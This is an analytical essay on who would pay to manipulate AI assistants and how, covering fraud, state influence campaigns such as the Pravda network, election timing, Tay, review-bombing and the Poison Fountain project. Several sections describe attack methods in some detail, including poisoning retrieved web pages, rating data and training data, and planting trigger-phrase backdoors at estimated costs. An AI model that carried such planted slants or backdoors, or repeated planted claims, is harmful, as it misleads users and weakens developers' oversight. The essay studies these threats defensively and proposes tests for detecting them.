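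Frieder and Zittrain (2007), in *Spam Works*, searched 1.8 million spam messages for share tips and matched them with trading data from January 2004 to July 2005. The tips covered more than 500 companies, nearly all on Pink Sheets, a lightly regulated market for small and obscure shares. The average share price was 67 cents. One of these shares was the most heavily traded in the sample on 4% of days without tips and 70% of days with tips.

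Frieder and Zittrain calculated that in the more heavily advertised half of the campaigns, a spammer who bought the day before the messages began and sold on the day they peaked would have gained an average of 4.29% in about two days, before trading costs. Someone who bought on the peak day and sold two days after the messages stopped lost about 5.4% on average. The researchers could not see who was trading, so the 4.29% is the return on a strategy that spammers probably followed. Some of the rise may have come from the spammers' own purchases.

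The gains and losses were small. A spammer who put $1,000 into each of the 420 campaigns would have made about $18,000, or $43 a campaign. Larger stakes would have earned more, but Frieder and Zittrain estimate that a typical cycle involved less than $100,000, so a 4.29% return would have been less than $4,290. A victim who invested $100 lost about $5, far less than callers lose to scammers posing as airlines.

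Spreading false claims about shares was profitable largely because email was cheap and reached many people at once. The most heavily promoted company in the sample had $36,842 of trading on its busiest day. Frieder and Zittrain estimate that if each buyer spent $100 and the spammers sent ten million messages, about 36 people responded per million messages. That is about 450 times the rate at which Storm's pharmacy messages drew orders, but the estimate generously assumes that the spam prompted every trade that day.

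An assistant could not easily reproduce this, because it only responds to people who ask it something. If one reader in a hundred acted on a recommendation, finding 360 buyers would take 36,000 people asking about the same obscure company on the same day. Email created that burst of interest by reaching people who hadn't asked. The vendors who sell influence over answers about company results don't have this problem, because investors already ask about those results.

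Changing the weights would suit the fraudster even less. He would have to buy the shares, wait for a model release without knowing its date, and then sell to a few buyers at a time over months. His own selling could push the price down faster than their buying pushed it up. In Hillel and colleagues' tests, planted financial news also mostly failed to carry over into written answers.

Someone might still be drawn to a version of the scheme because, as Frieder and Zittrain point out, a share tip doesn't require a reply or payment, which leaves the authorities little to trace. Many of the messages disclosed that the sender had been paid and would be selling, and people still bought the shares.

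### When victims complain

Changing a model's weights is largely self-defeating for fraudsters who rob people directly. A false answer that reaches every user will produce complaints sooner than one that reaches a few, so the effect will be shorter and the chance of punishment higher. The break-even condition can show how far this argument holds.

Suppose a fraction *r* of victims make a complaint that reaches the developer, and the developer acts after *k* complaints. The number of victims per day is N·Δ·a, so the fraud lasts

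L = k / (r·N·Δ·a)

days. Putting this into the left side of the condition gives

N·Δ·a·m·s·L = m·s·k / r.

If one victim in ten complains and the developer acts after five complaints, the fraud ends after about 50 victims, or $40,000 at $800 each, regardless of the number of questions or the size of the effect. The airline fraudster above, with 0.85 victims a day, would take 59 days to reach 50 victims. If he reached ten times as many people, it would take six days. He would spend less on upkeep but would not steal any more money.

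This assumes that the developer acts at once. OpenAI took about three days to begin reversing the GPT-4o update. During a similar delay, the larger fraud would claim about 25 further victims and the smaller fraud two or three, so the larger fraud would take in roughly $18,000 more. That might justify a larger campaign if it cost nothing extra, but not months of waiting for a new model.

A fraudster who relies on retrieval can start again with a new phone number the next day. One who relies on the model's weights must wait for another release, and the developer can block his number without retraining. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address in generated code against lists of known scams before the user sees it. They knew of no commercial model that did this. Developers could check phone numbers the same way.

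The penalty for manipulating an assistant matters less to fraudsters than to companies, because fraudsters already risk prison for theft and the manipulation would add little to their punishment. It may make them more likely to be caught, though, because a fraud that affected every ChatGPT user would draw far more attention than a hacked clinic website. Frieder and Zittrain thought stock spammers did well partly because each campaign was too small to interest the authorities, while the proceeds added up over time. Thieves who understand this would prefer many small frauds to a single large one.

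The objection is much weaker for insecure code. If customer records leak two years after a company adopts the code, the company may never connect the leak to the assistant's suggestion, so *r* is close to zero and the effect could last until somebody tests for it. The same delay makes the attack unattractive to anyone who needs money quickly.

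## Governments and political campaigns

Governments can wait longer than thieves for a campaign to take effect because their ministries get their budgets in advance and seldom have to show a profit. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) reports that Israel raised its public diplomacy budget from $150 million in 2025 to $730 million in 2026. Meanwhile, Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) notes that the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of Israel rose from 53% to 60% in a year. A government may respond to results like these by spending more, whereas a spammer would have given up.

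The break-even condition needs two changes for politics. Brindlewater gains nothing from a shopper who comes to like its filter slightly more but does not buy one, whereas a government may be satisfied if millions of people think slightly better of it. The chance of a profitable act and the profit per act, *a* and *m*, therefore give way to *v*, the most the government would pay to alter one answer. The attacker's share *s* also drops out, because a government loses nothing when its allies benefit from the same change in opinion. That leaves

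N·Δ·v·L > C + u·L + F.

A government's contractor collects its fee whether or not anyone changes their mind, so manipulation attempts that waste public money can go on for years. A pharmacy affiliate whose spam failed had more reason to stop, because it earned no commission and bore the loss.

### What one altered answer is worth

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far an AI can move people's political opinions. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had chatted with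 an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Ordinary people hired online shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, prepared for about eight hours and shifted views by 8.3 points, while the AI shifted them by 12.9. In a second experiment, coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them helped only slightly, if at all. The debaters matched the AI when the researchers made it write short messages at a human typing speed, which cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

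In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

A poisoned assistant would probably do less than this per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to persuade and paid people to talk to it, whereas an assistant with slightly altered weights might add one slanted sentence to an otherwise ordinary answer. But people use assistants for years, and the researchers think the real-world effect may depend on how often people talk to assistants. Nobody has measured how a hundred slightly slanted answers affect one person.

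The prices that political persuaders already pay give a rough range for *v*. Israel's government hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, to reach young Americans. According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, the government at first paid $1.5 million a month and required at least 50 million impressions (times a piece of content is shown to someone). That is three cents per impression, or a little less allowing for the other work the fee covered.

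Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary persuaders £12 an hour, which gives a higher figure. At that rate, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 and moves someone by 4.7 points. Moving someone by 12.9 points would cost about £7.70, or roughly $10.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. Suppose one in a hundred asks about a particular war once during a year, and a manipulator raises the share of favorable answers by two percentage points, as in Brindlewater's case. That makes 240,000 altered answers, worth $7,200 at three cents each or $2.4 million at $10 each. A government that cared only about opinions the following year would get about a seventh of the persuasion, so the higher figure would drop to around $350,000. If it also cared only about Americans, it would have to leave out most of ChatGPT's users.

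The range of *v* is too wide to say whether steering answers is worth the cost. The hypothetical campaigns for changing weights cost between $33 and about $100,000. A government could justify any of them at the higher values of *v*, but only the cheaper ones at three cents an answer.

### Websites written for chatbots

Clock Tower X's work for Israel is the best-documented attempt by a government to influence assistants' answers, because American law requires firms that campaign for foreign governments to disclose their contracts. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, reported in September 2025 that the original $6 million contract promised websites and content to "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The campaign's official purpose was to combat antisemitism.

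The firm's partner, Market Brew, built a simulated AI platform to test which pages an assistant would pick up. According to Axios, Market Brew found that assistants favored well-sourced, tightly organized pages in a factual tone. The Washington Examiner counted 11 websites, including one about Israel's peace agreements and one criticizing Iran. Each site has a statement that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of the State of Israel, but The Intercept points out that a chatbot user would have to ask for sources, click a link and scroll to the bottom of the page to see it. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that the filings were public and that the sites corrected false claims.

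The contract's price rose quickly. Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, found an increase to $9 million in December 2025. In a filing the following June, Clock Tower X (2026) listed payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, described only as digital advertising. The Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front* puts the total at $46.5 million over a year. The Quincy Institute and The Intercept are critics of Israel's government, but these figures come from the contractor's own filings.

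Most of that money was unrelated to chatbots. Of the first $15 million or so, the firm passed $13 million on to other companies, including $6 million to SparkFire, which sends people AI-written text messages. Just under $5 million went to a Republican strategist's firm for advertising, polling and other services. The cost of the websites is not listed separately, but it must have been a small part of the total.

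A newer Israeli project gives a better idea of the price. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) describes the Hanover Institute, a website that looks like an American think tank and published at least 100 reports in just over a week in August. Many of the titles are questions a chatbot user might ask. An AI detector rated 11 of 12 sampled reports as machine-written with high confidence, and 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* also describes the reports as AI-written. A disclaimer names the Israeli government's advertising agency. Israel has paid Piro, the firm that created the site, $900,000, or up to $9,000 a report so far, while a Chinese GEO vendor would charge a few dollars for an article.

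Evidence that any of this works is mixed. Parscale's team told Axios that popular assistants were using its material, but the team would not share data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in words taken from one of the sites, the answer cited none of the sites. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. But a July 2026 investigation by the news outlet Drop Site, as reported by Responsible Statecraft, found that chatbots did cite the sites and that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini had been "successfully trained" on their content. The tests took place months apart, so the sites may have become easier to find. The claim about training is harder to accept, because an assistant that has just fetched a page can give the same answer as one that was trained on it.

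Market Brew's technology chief, Scott Stouffer, told Axios it was a misconception that anyone could influence AI systems directly. He described the job, part of a multimillion-dollar contract, as making information more likely to be retrieved.

### The Pravda network

Russia's best-known effort, the Pravda network, relies on volume. It consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Danshyna reports in *Don't ask ChatGPT* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, nearly 10,000 a day. She also cites Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, which concluded that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the network.

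The network's budget is not public. At the lowest price Chinese GEO vendors charge, 3.6 million articles would cost about $5 million. The network presumably spends much less, because it copies its material instead of writing it.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argues that the Pravda network publishes its articles to influence chatbots' results rather than to sway readers directly (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Moscow and set up fake local news sites, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that promoting Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. Dougan's sites are a separate operation, so his remark is only indirect evidence of what Pravda's operators intend.

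NewsGuard audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false claims from the Moscow-based Pravda network about 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2% (The Decoder, *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*). Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta.

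NewsGuard had found almost the same rate nine months earlier, when it tested chatbots on claims from Dougan's sites and they repeated those claims in a third of responses (Sadeghi, 2024, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*). The two networks were very different, so the similar rates may be a coincidence, but they could also mean that the rate depends more on how NewsGuard chooses and words its questions than on what either network did.

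### Manipulation or missing information

Other researchers got a much lower figure when they audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025 (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review). They wrote 13 questions based on Pravda's claims, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's, and put each question to eight separate instances of each chatbot, four in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the site to support the claim.

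Chatbots might cite Pravda sites because of "LLM grooming" or because of data voids. LLM grooming means flooding the web with false claims so that models learn them in training or find them through search. A data void is a subject with so little reliable coverage that a search turns up whatever poor sources exist. All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia that matched stories found only on Pravda sites. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions, including those about widely debunked claims.

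They also criticize NewsGuard for not releasing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as false. These complaints are reasonable, but their own audit, which they call preliminary, used only 13 questions in English on a single day. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so the result may reflect Microsoft's choice of sources as much as chatbots in general.

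The two explanations are also less opposed than the title suggests. A page planted to groom models can succeed because it fills a data void. Someone who wants to influence assistants would do best to publish on subjects that nobody else covers, as the Fudan researchers found with their invented concept. The researchers accept that people can create some voids on purpose.

Their results do support a limit on what a network like this can achieve. Many people ask about famous wars, but Δ is small because assistants have plenty of other sources on them. Δ can be large for an obscure claim, but N is tiny. The exception would be the first hours after a bombing or an assassination, when millions of people ask about something that reliable reporters have not yet covered. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day could exploit those hours through retrieval, but the model's weights could not be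 updated in time.

### Telling weights from retrieval

Neither audit could show that Pravda had changed a model's weights, because both tested chatbots that could search the web. A few further tests would distinguish claims a model has learned from claims it has just looked up.

| Test | Claim is in the weights | Assistant retrieves the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off web search and ask again | The claim still appears | The claim disappears |
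| Remove the network's sites from search results | The claim still appears | The claim disappears, unless other sites carry it |
| Ask an older model, trained before the claim existed, with search switched on | The claim does not appear | The claim appears |
| Publish reliable reporting on the subject | The claim survives when search is off | The claim fades within days |

The first test is the most useful, and it is easy to run on open models, where a researcher can be sure that the model isn't fetching web pages. Even then, the model may have picked up the claim from a newspaper article debunking it, so researchers could look for details that appear only in the network's copies, such as a misspelled name. A model that repeated several of these details without searching would almost certainly have trained on the copies.

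Developers could get stronger evidence by training two copies of a small model, one with the network's articles and one without, and comparing their output. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with products. The comparison would show whether 3.6 million articles have any effect when mixed with everything else a developer collects, and whether developers' ordinary filtering of duplicate text already removes most of them.

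To distinguish manipulation from a gap in coverage, researchers would need to vary the number of planted pages while holding reliable coverage constant, and then do the reverse. If ten times as many Pravda articles made no difference but one reliable news report did, the gap would be the problem and the network's mass publishing would be largely wasted effort. No published study appears to have done this for a political subject.

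### States

Poisoning ratings would cost a state very little. The campaign that planted a new claim costs $3,081, about what Israel pays Clock Tower X every half hour. Political opinion also seems to be the output that ratings can change most easily, because an assistant can already describe a war from either side and would only need to favor one description more often. Bowen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to be hostile to Joe Biden, and OpenAI's checks did not block it.

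A state might hesitate to pay for ratings because it would have nothing to show for the money. Clock Tower X is judged under its contract on "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches. A contractor that publishes web pages can at least show a ministry a page, its view count or an answer that cites it, while one that sent in 5,000 ratings could show only that it had sent them. The Misinformation Review researchers note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, which is easier when they can point to 3.6 million articles.

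The penalties also differ between states. Israel depends on American goodwill and works through registered firms whose websites carry a disclosure. A thumbs up can't carry a disclosure, so a registered firm that poisoned ratings would probably break the law, and its client would face a scandal in the country it was trying to win over. Russia has less goodwill to lose, and its supporters already have ChatGPT accounts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that OpenAI banned a group of them in August 2026 for using ChatGPT to help spread propaganda. No one has accused them of trying to change the model. But the bans show that OpenAI looks for such users, and a state that used the same accounts to rate answers would risk losing both its propaganda and its ratings operation.

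An intelligence service planning for a crisis would have the best reason to prefer manipulating a model's weights. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) discusses dormant poisoning, in which a manipulation stays inactive until a particular event or phrase triggers it. A service could plant such a manipulation years before needing it, would not have to produce monthly results, and would value the lack of any visible source. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that manipulations triggered by a rare phrase are also the easiest to plant. Hershkovitz wrote for an Israeli institute with support from the country's defense ministry and cyber directorate, which have an interest in taking the threat seriously. Of the primer's four illustrative cases, only the Pravda network is linked to a state, and it is not dormant.

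Most states that want to influence public opinion would therefore probably settle for publishing pages that models retrieve. Whenever developers trained on those pages, the states would get some poisoning as a by-product.

### Campaigns with an election date

A domestic campaign has a deadline. If the vote is T days away and a method takes *d* days to affect answers, the effect can be useful for at most

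L ≤ T − d

days, however long it lasts afterwards. A GEO vendor promises results in about a week. Text that a developer crawls for training took about four months to reach the public in the case of GPT-6 Astra. With 180 days to go, a campaign could get up to 173 useful days from retrieval and 60 from a new model. With 100 days to go, the new model would arrive too late.

For the American elections of November 2026, a campaign that wanted Astra to repeat its claims would have had to publish them by May, when several states had not yet chosen their candidates. The campaign could not have known the release date, and its claims could not have addressed anything an opponent said that summer. Assistants could have repeated a claim about an opponent's September scandal before the vote only through retrieval.

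The fading of persuasion is another, weaker reason for campaigns to target web pages rather than weights. The AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments shrank by about 85% over several months, so answers in the last weeks before an election matter much more than earlier ones. A campaign that influenced the weights of a model released in September would lose little, because voters would still be using the model in those weeks. But a campaign can adjust web pages in the final fortnight according to what voters are asking, and it cannot do that with weights.

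Ratings would reach a continuously updated assistant faster. Grok is the assistant most likely to be updated this way, though nobody outside SpaceXAI knows how quickly a rating takes effect. A campaign would face opposition that Brindlewater does not. Few people care enough about jug filters to rate answers on them, but millions have opinions about a presidential candidate, and the other side's supporters would rate the same answers the opposite way without being asked. A campaign would also lose votes if it were caught.

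A campaign can also run its own AI that texts voters and argues for whatever the campaign chooses. SparkFire claims to persuade 45% of the people it messages, but that figure is advertising rather than a measurement. The harder part is getting strangers to reply. People already consult AI assistants, so a campaign would still want its pages to appear in those assistants' answers.

Unlike a candidate, a permanent political party will also contest later elections, so a slant that appears in a model after the vote still has some value. But the party would have to justify the expense to donors who mostly care about the coming election.

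### Governments that can give orders

Some governments can tell a developer what to do, so they don't need to deceive it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold the country's "core socialist values", and a company that fails to comply risks losing permission to operate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that those who build and control AI systems could tilt political contests by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. A government with authority over the developer can make that decision itself.

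A government that can give a developer orders doesn't have to get data past filters or outweigh honest ratings. It can order changes to the model's weights, its system prompt and the pages it retrieves, and the developer pays for the work. The government doesn't need to insist on changing the weights, because a system prompt can be edited quickly. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's in one night, and a Chinese developer could presumably do the same on the day an official complained. Training takes longer but is harder for users to get around, so a government that wanted lasting compliance would probably ask for both.

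This gives the government a reason to oppose poisoning at home, since anyone else who can change the model weakens its control. That may be partly why Chinese officials see poisoning as an ideological threat.

A government can order only developers in its own country to slant their models, but the slant can still spread abroad. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, and products that foreign companies build on them may inherit any slant the developers trained in. To influence ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the Chinese government would have to publish web pages or manipulate ratings, as any other foreign state would.

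## Jailbreak communities, trolls and opponents of AI

Some people would try to manipulate a language model without government funding or any prospect of income. Jailbreakers want answers that a developer has trained its model to refuse, and perhaps the respect of other jailbreakers. Trolls enjoy making a chatbot say something ridiculous or vile. Opponents of AI want to damage an industry they think exploits artists or endangers humanity.

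The break-even condition is little help in predicting what these groups will do, because each person takes part for as long as it seems worth the trouble and nobody adds up the total. Volunteers work for free, and they already have accounts, some of them years old, which would probably get past a developer's filters more easily than accounts that Brindlewater bought last week. The 5,000 ratings that would cost Brindlewater about $3,081 would cost nothing if 5,000 volunteers each gave five minutes. Money wouldn't stop these groups from trying, so the forecast depends on whether changing a model's weights would get them anything they couldn't get sooner another way.

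### Refused answers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone who finds one gets the refused answer within seconds. Developers block jailbreaks when they learn of them, but people keep finding more. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that researchers have often jailbroken models with handwritten prompts and no access to the weights, and that prompts developed on open models can also work on commercial ones.

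People who want refused content can also download a model that doesn't refuse. According to GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, many models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, are advertised as uncensored. A security researcher who scanned more than three million repositories there found malware in five such models. One publisher's versions stole passwords saved in the user's browser and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Downloading a model is therefore a little risky, and the model is usually weaker than a leading commercial assistant. But the process takes an afternoon, and no developer can withdraw the model afterwards.

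If a jailbreaker changed a commercial model's weights so that it stopped refusing all users, the developer would notice. OpenAI's checks caught the models that Bowen and colleagues had trained to answer harmful requests. A backdoor, which is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, would work better for a jailbreaker because the model would still refuse everyone else.

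Rando and Tramèr tested whether an attacker among the people a developer hires to compare answers could plant a backdoor in a language model. They used about 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic, in which people had chosen the less harmful of two replies. They altered a share of these so that harmful replies counted as better whenever a secret trigger was present. Then they trained a reward model on the comparisons and used its scores to train language models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

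The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before poisoning, it scored the safer reply higher in about 75% of test pairs. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, or about 210, it did so in 44% of pairs when the trigger was present. The language models were much more resistant. They complied with harmful requests across all subjects only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or about 2,100. Poisoning 3% was enough if the researchers ran the last stage of training twice, or if they poisoned only prompts about murder, though that backdoor worked poorly on other subjects. Without the trigger, the models stayed as safe as before, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

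Rando and Tramèr say that controlling 5% of the ratings is likely impractical for an attacker. They suspect that this kind of training tolerates bad ratings because honest raters disagree so often. But they only varied the share within one set of ratings, so their results can't show whether an attacker needs 5% of the ratings or about 2,100 of them. At the prices assumed for Brindlewater, 2,100 ratings would cost about $1,300, while 5% of a million ratings would cost about $31,000. Publishing poisoned pages looks no easier, since jailbreaking was the only one of four attacks that had no measurable effect after later training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

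Rando and Tramèr's attacker compared replies from a model without safety training, so there was usually a harmful one to reward. A commercial assistant refuses harmful requests, so a jailbreaker would have no harmful reply to reward. He would first need a prompt that made the assistant comply, and that prompt would already give him what he wanted.

A backdoor would last longer than a jailbreak prompt and might work on more subjects. But the jailbreaker would have to keep it secret, and jailbreakers earn their reputations by sharing what they find. A backdoor would be more useful to a small criminal group that needed forbidden help for years than to a community of enthusiasts. Even that group would have to weigh months of uncertain work against running an uncensored model on its own computer.

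### What Tay learned and what it repeated

In a well-known case, trolls manipulated Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay wrote in the casual style of a young American, and its website carried the claim that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day it was posting racist abuse. It had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

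Some of Tay's worst tweets involved no learning, although people often cite Tay as a model that its users corrupted by teaching it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) explains that users asked Tay to repeat what they had written, and it did. This would have worked even if Tay's weights had never changed.

Tay also wrote offensive tweets of its own after first parroting users, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Users' messages may have changed the model, but Tay may also have drawn on earlier messages in the same conversation, or on text Microsoft had trained it on before release. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed a coordinated attack by "a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but Microsoft did not disclose what the vulnerability was. A spokesperson told eWeek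 that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like a description of Tay repeating users than of a change to its weights.

Tay is good evidence that strangers will gather to corrupt a chatbot for fun, but poor evidence that they can poison its weights. The trolls also got an unusually quick reward, because each of Tay's replies appeared in public within moments. A thumbs up in ChatGPT has no immediate result for trolls to laugh at, and any effect would appear months later in other people's private conversations. Grok is closer to Tay because it posts on X, but trolls could not count on a quick effect there either.

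### Two thousand one-star reviews

Crowds have also targeted ratings. In July 2017 CNN traced the man who had made a video of Donald Trump wrestling a figure with CNN's logo for a head, and said it would not publish his name. Some readers took the wording as a threat. Digiday's *CNN's mobile app is under siege from Trump supporters* reports that on 5 July a user of the message board 4chan started a thread calling for one-star reviews of CNN's app. More than 2,000 arrived within nine hours, the app's rating fell to one star, and the thread's author declared success.

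The crowd succeeded with so few reviews partly because of how Apple calculated the rating. Wyrich observed in *CNN apps on Android, Apple hit with flood of one-star reviews* that the reviews counted against the app's current version, while earlier versions still showed a normal mix. The score was based on only 2,286 reviewers when it reached one star, according to the Washington Examiner's *CNN app savaged as ‘fake news’ by reviewers*. Google's store still gave the Android app 3.8 stars two days after the thread began, although most of its recent reviews were one-star.

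About 200 ratings strengthened an existing habit in Hillel and colleagues' small models, so a crowd that left two thousand in nine hours could certainly supply enough. One-star reviews all lower the same average, and everyone can see it fall, but people who gave a thumbs down to whatever an assistant told them would be rejecting thousands of unrelated answers, and the effects would mostly cancel. To teach the assistant something, they would have to agree on a claim, get the assistant to make it, and reward that answer, all without seeing a score.

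Mass negative ratings can also help the target. Fortune (2020) reported that the Trump campaign's app had collected more than 103,000 one-star reviews and had an average rating of 1.2. People had to download the app before they could review it, so the protest pushed it up the rankings. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) found in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* that fake negative reviews in Apple's App Store also moved the targeted apps up the charts. Opponents of AI who rated answers in bulk would likewise add to the user count that a developer can report to investors.

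### Jokes that need no training

Trolls who want a chatbot to say something absurd can now publish it online and wait for the chatbot's search to find it. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours. At that speed, it must have reached them through retrieval, not through training as Schneier's title suggests.

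A Reddit group called r/poisonai tries to manipulate AI systems as a hobby. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June its members posted that Trump had died of rabies after his vice-president bit him, and the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary presented this as true. The summary cited a false news article and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo*. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" its assistant, and corrected the answer.

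Trump's supposed death was only days or weeks old, so the model could hardly have learned about it in training. The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies* reports that the false article came from a fake news site, apparently run largely by AI, that had picked the story up from the Reddit group. A developer can easily block one Reddit group but would find it harder to block every site that copies from it.

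Reddit is a convenient place for such jokes because assistants rely on it heavily. Cornell research described in Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz* found that user-written pages, including Reddit and Wikipedia, appeared in the answers to about half of all queries. As few as 13 words could be enough to make an AI agent repeat manipulated content. Trolls who can get results this quickly have little reason to wait for a training run.

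### Feeding the crawlers

Opponents of AI have more reason to care about weights, because they want models to become worse for everyone. Poison Fountain, a project with that aim, began in January 2026. Its website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species, and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Futurism, the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages, where people won't see them but the crawlers that collect training data will. The links lead to code containing logic errors and other bugs.

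An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the group's members work for major American AI companies. If so, they would know more than most people about which data the companies discard. They could probably also do more harm from inside the companies than through other people's websites, so either they are reluctant to go that far or the claim is exaggerated.

SC Media reports that the project drew on research showing that a small amount of malicious data can do significant harm. But the best-known result of that kind, in which Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, depended on a rare trigger phrase. Bad code meant to make a model worse at programming in general has to compete with all the sound code in the training data. To make up even 0.1% of a trillion-token training set, the project would need about 600,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.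 Software can easily generate that many, so the project's success depends on whether they get past the developers' filters. Buggy code may also be a poor choice, because developers can run the programs a model writes in later training and penalize the model when they fail.

The project's supporters also limit its reach. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for a popular type of web forum, puts the hidden links on every page it generates for visitors who are not logged in. By default, it also uses robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, to ask crawlers to keep away from the poisoned pages. A company that obeys the file will therefore never collect the poison. This seems fair, but it protects any large developer that complies.

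Nobody appears to have measured any effect on a commercial model, either here or for Nightshade, a tool that makes small changes to artists' pictures so that AI systems learn from them badly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says that artists have embraced Nightshade. Their use of it shows that people are willing to poison training data, but it is weak evidence about language models because Nightshade targets systems that learn from images. The article also argues that poisoning could harm the wrong people, since hospitals and banks often use models with narrower training data and fewer checks.

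Even sympathizers disagree about whether manipulating models counts as protest. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can often do it, and mentions that Google's AI described an invented cat in a top hat as speaking Cantonese. He doubts that such tricks amount to resistance against the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-written text. The search company corrects one answer and keeps collecting artists' work.

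### How long volunteers keep going

Volunteers get bored and their campaigns fade, but the history of app reviews suggests that another piece of news can revive a campaign without anyone paying for it, so boredom alone is not a reason to dismiss all these groups. CNN's rating recovered on 10 July 2017, five days after the 4chan thread, when an update reset the count. People noticed and started again, and more than 95% of the new version's reviews gave one star. Digiday's *Conservative trolls are attacking publishers’ app store ratings* had reported earlier attacks on CNN and other news apps after the 2016 election. In 2021 Google deleted nearly 100,000 reviews of Robinhood, an investment app that had stopped customers buying certain popular shares. Within days thousands of new reviews had pushed it back to one star, according to Slashdot's *Robinhood Plummets Back Down To a One-Star Rating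 on Google Play*.

How much the fading matters depends on when a developer trains. Suppose volunteers send R ratings on the first day and a share ρ of them return each day after that. The total they send is

R + Rρ + Rρ² + … = R / (1 − ρ).

If 2,000 people each send one rating a day and half of those remaining drop out each day, they will send about 4,000 ratings in total. Only two people will still be taking part by the tenth day after the start. This drop in participation would matter for a continuously updated model such as Cursor's. But a developer that retrains periodically could still have all 4,000 ratings when it prepares the next release. A campaign against that kind of product needs only one busy week and ratings that get past the filters.

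Organizing in public makes a campaign easier to filter. A call for volunteers has to name the target and the method, so a developer's staff can read it and throw out every rating on that subject. The volunteers would face few other consequences. Google told Digiday that accusing an app of spreading fake news did not break its rules, and Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group was clearly satire.

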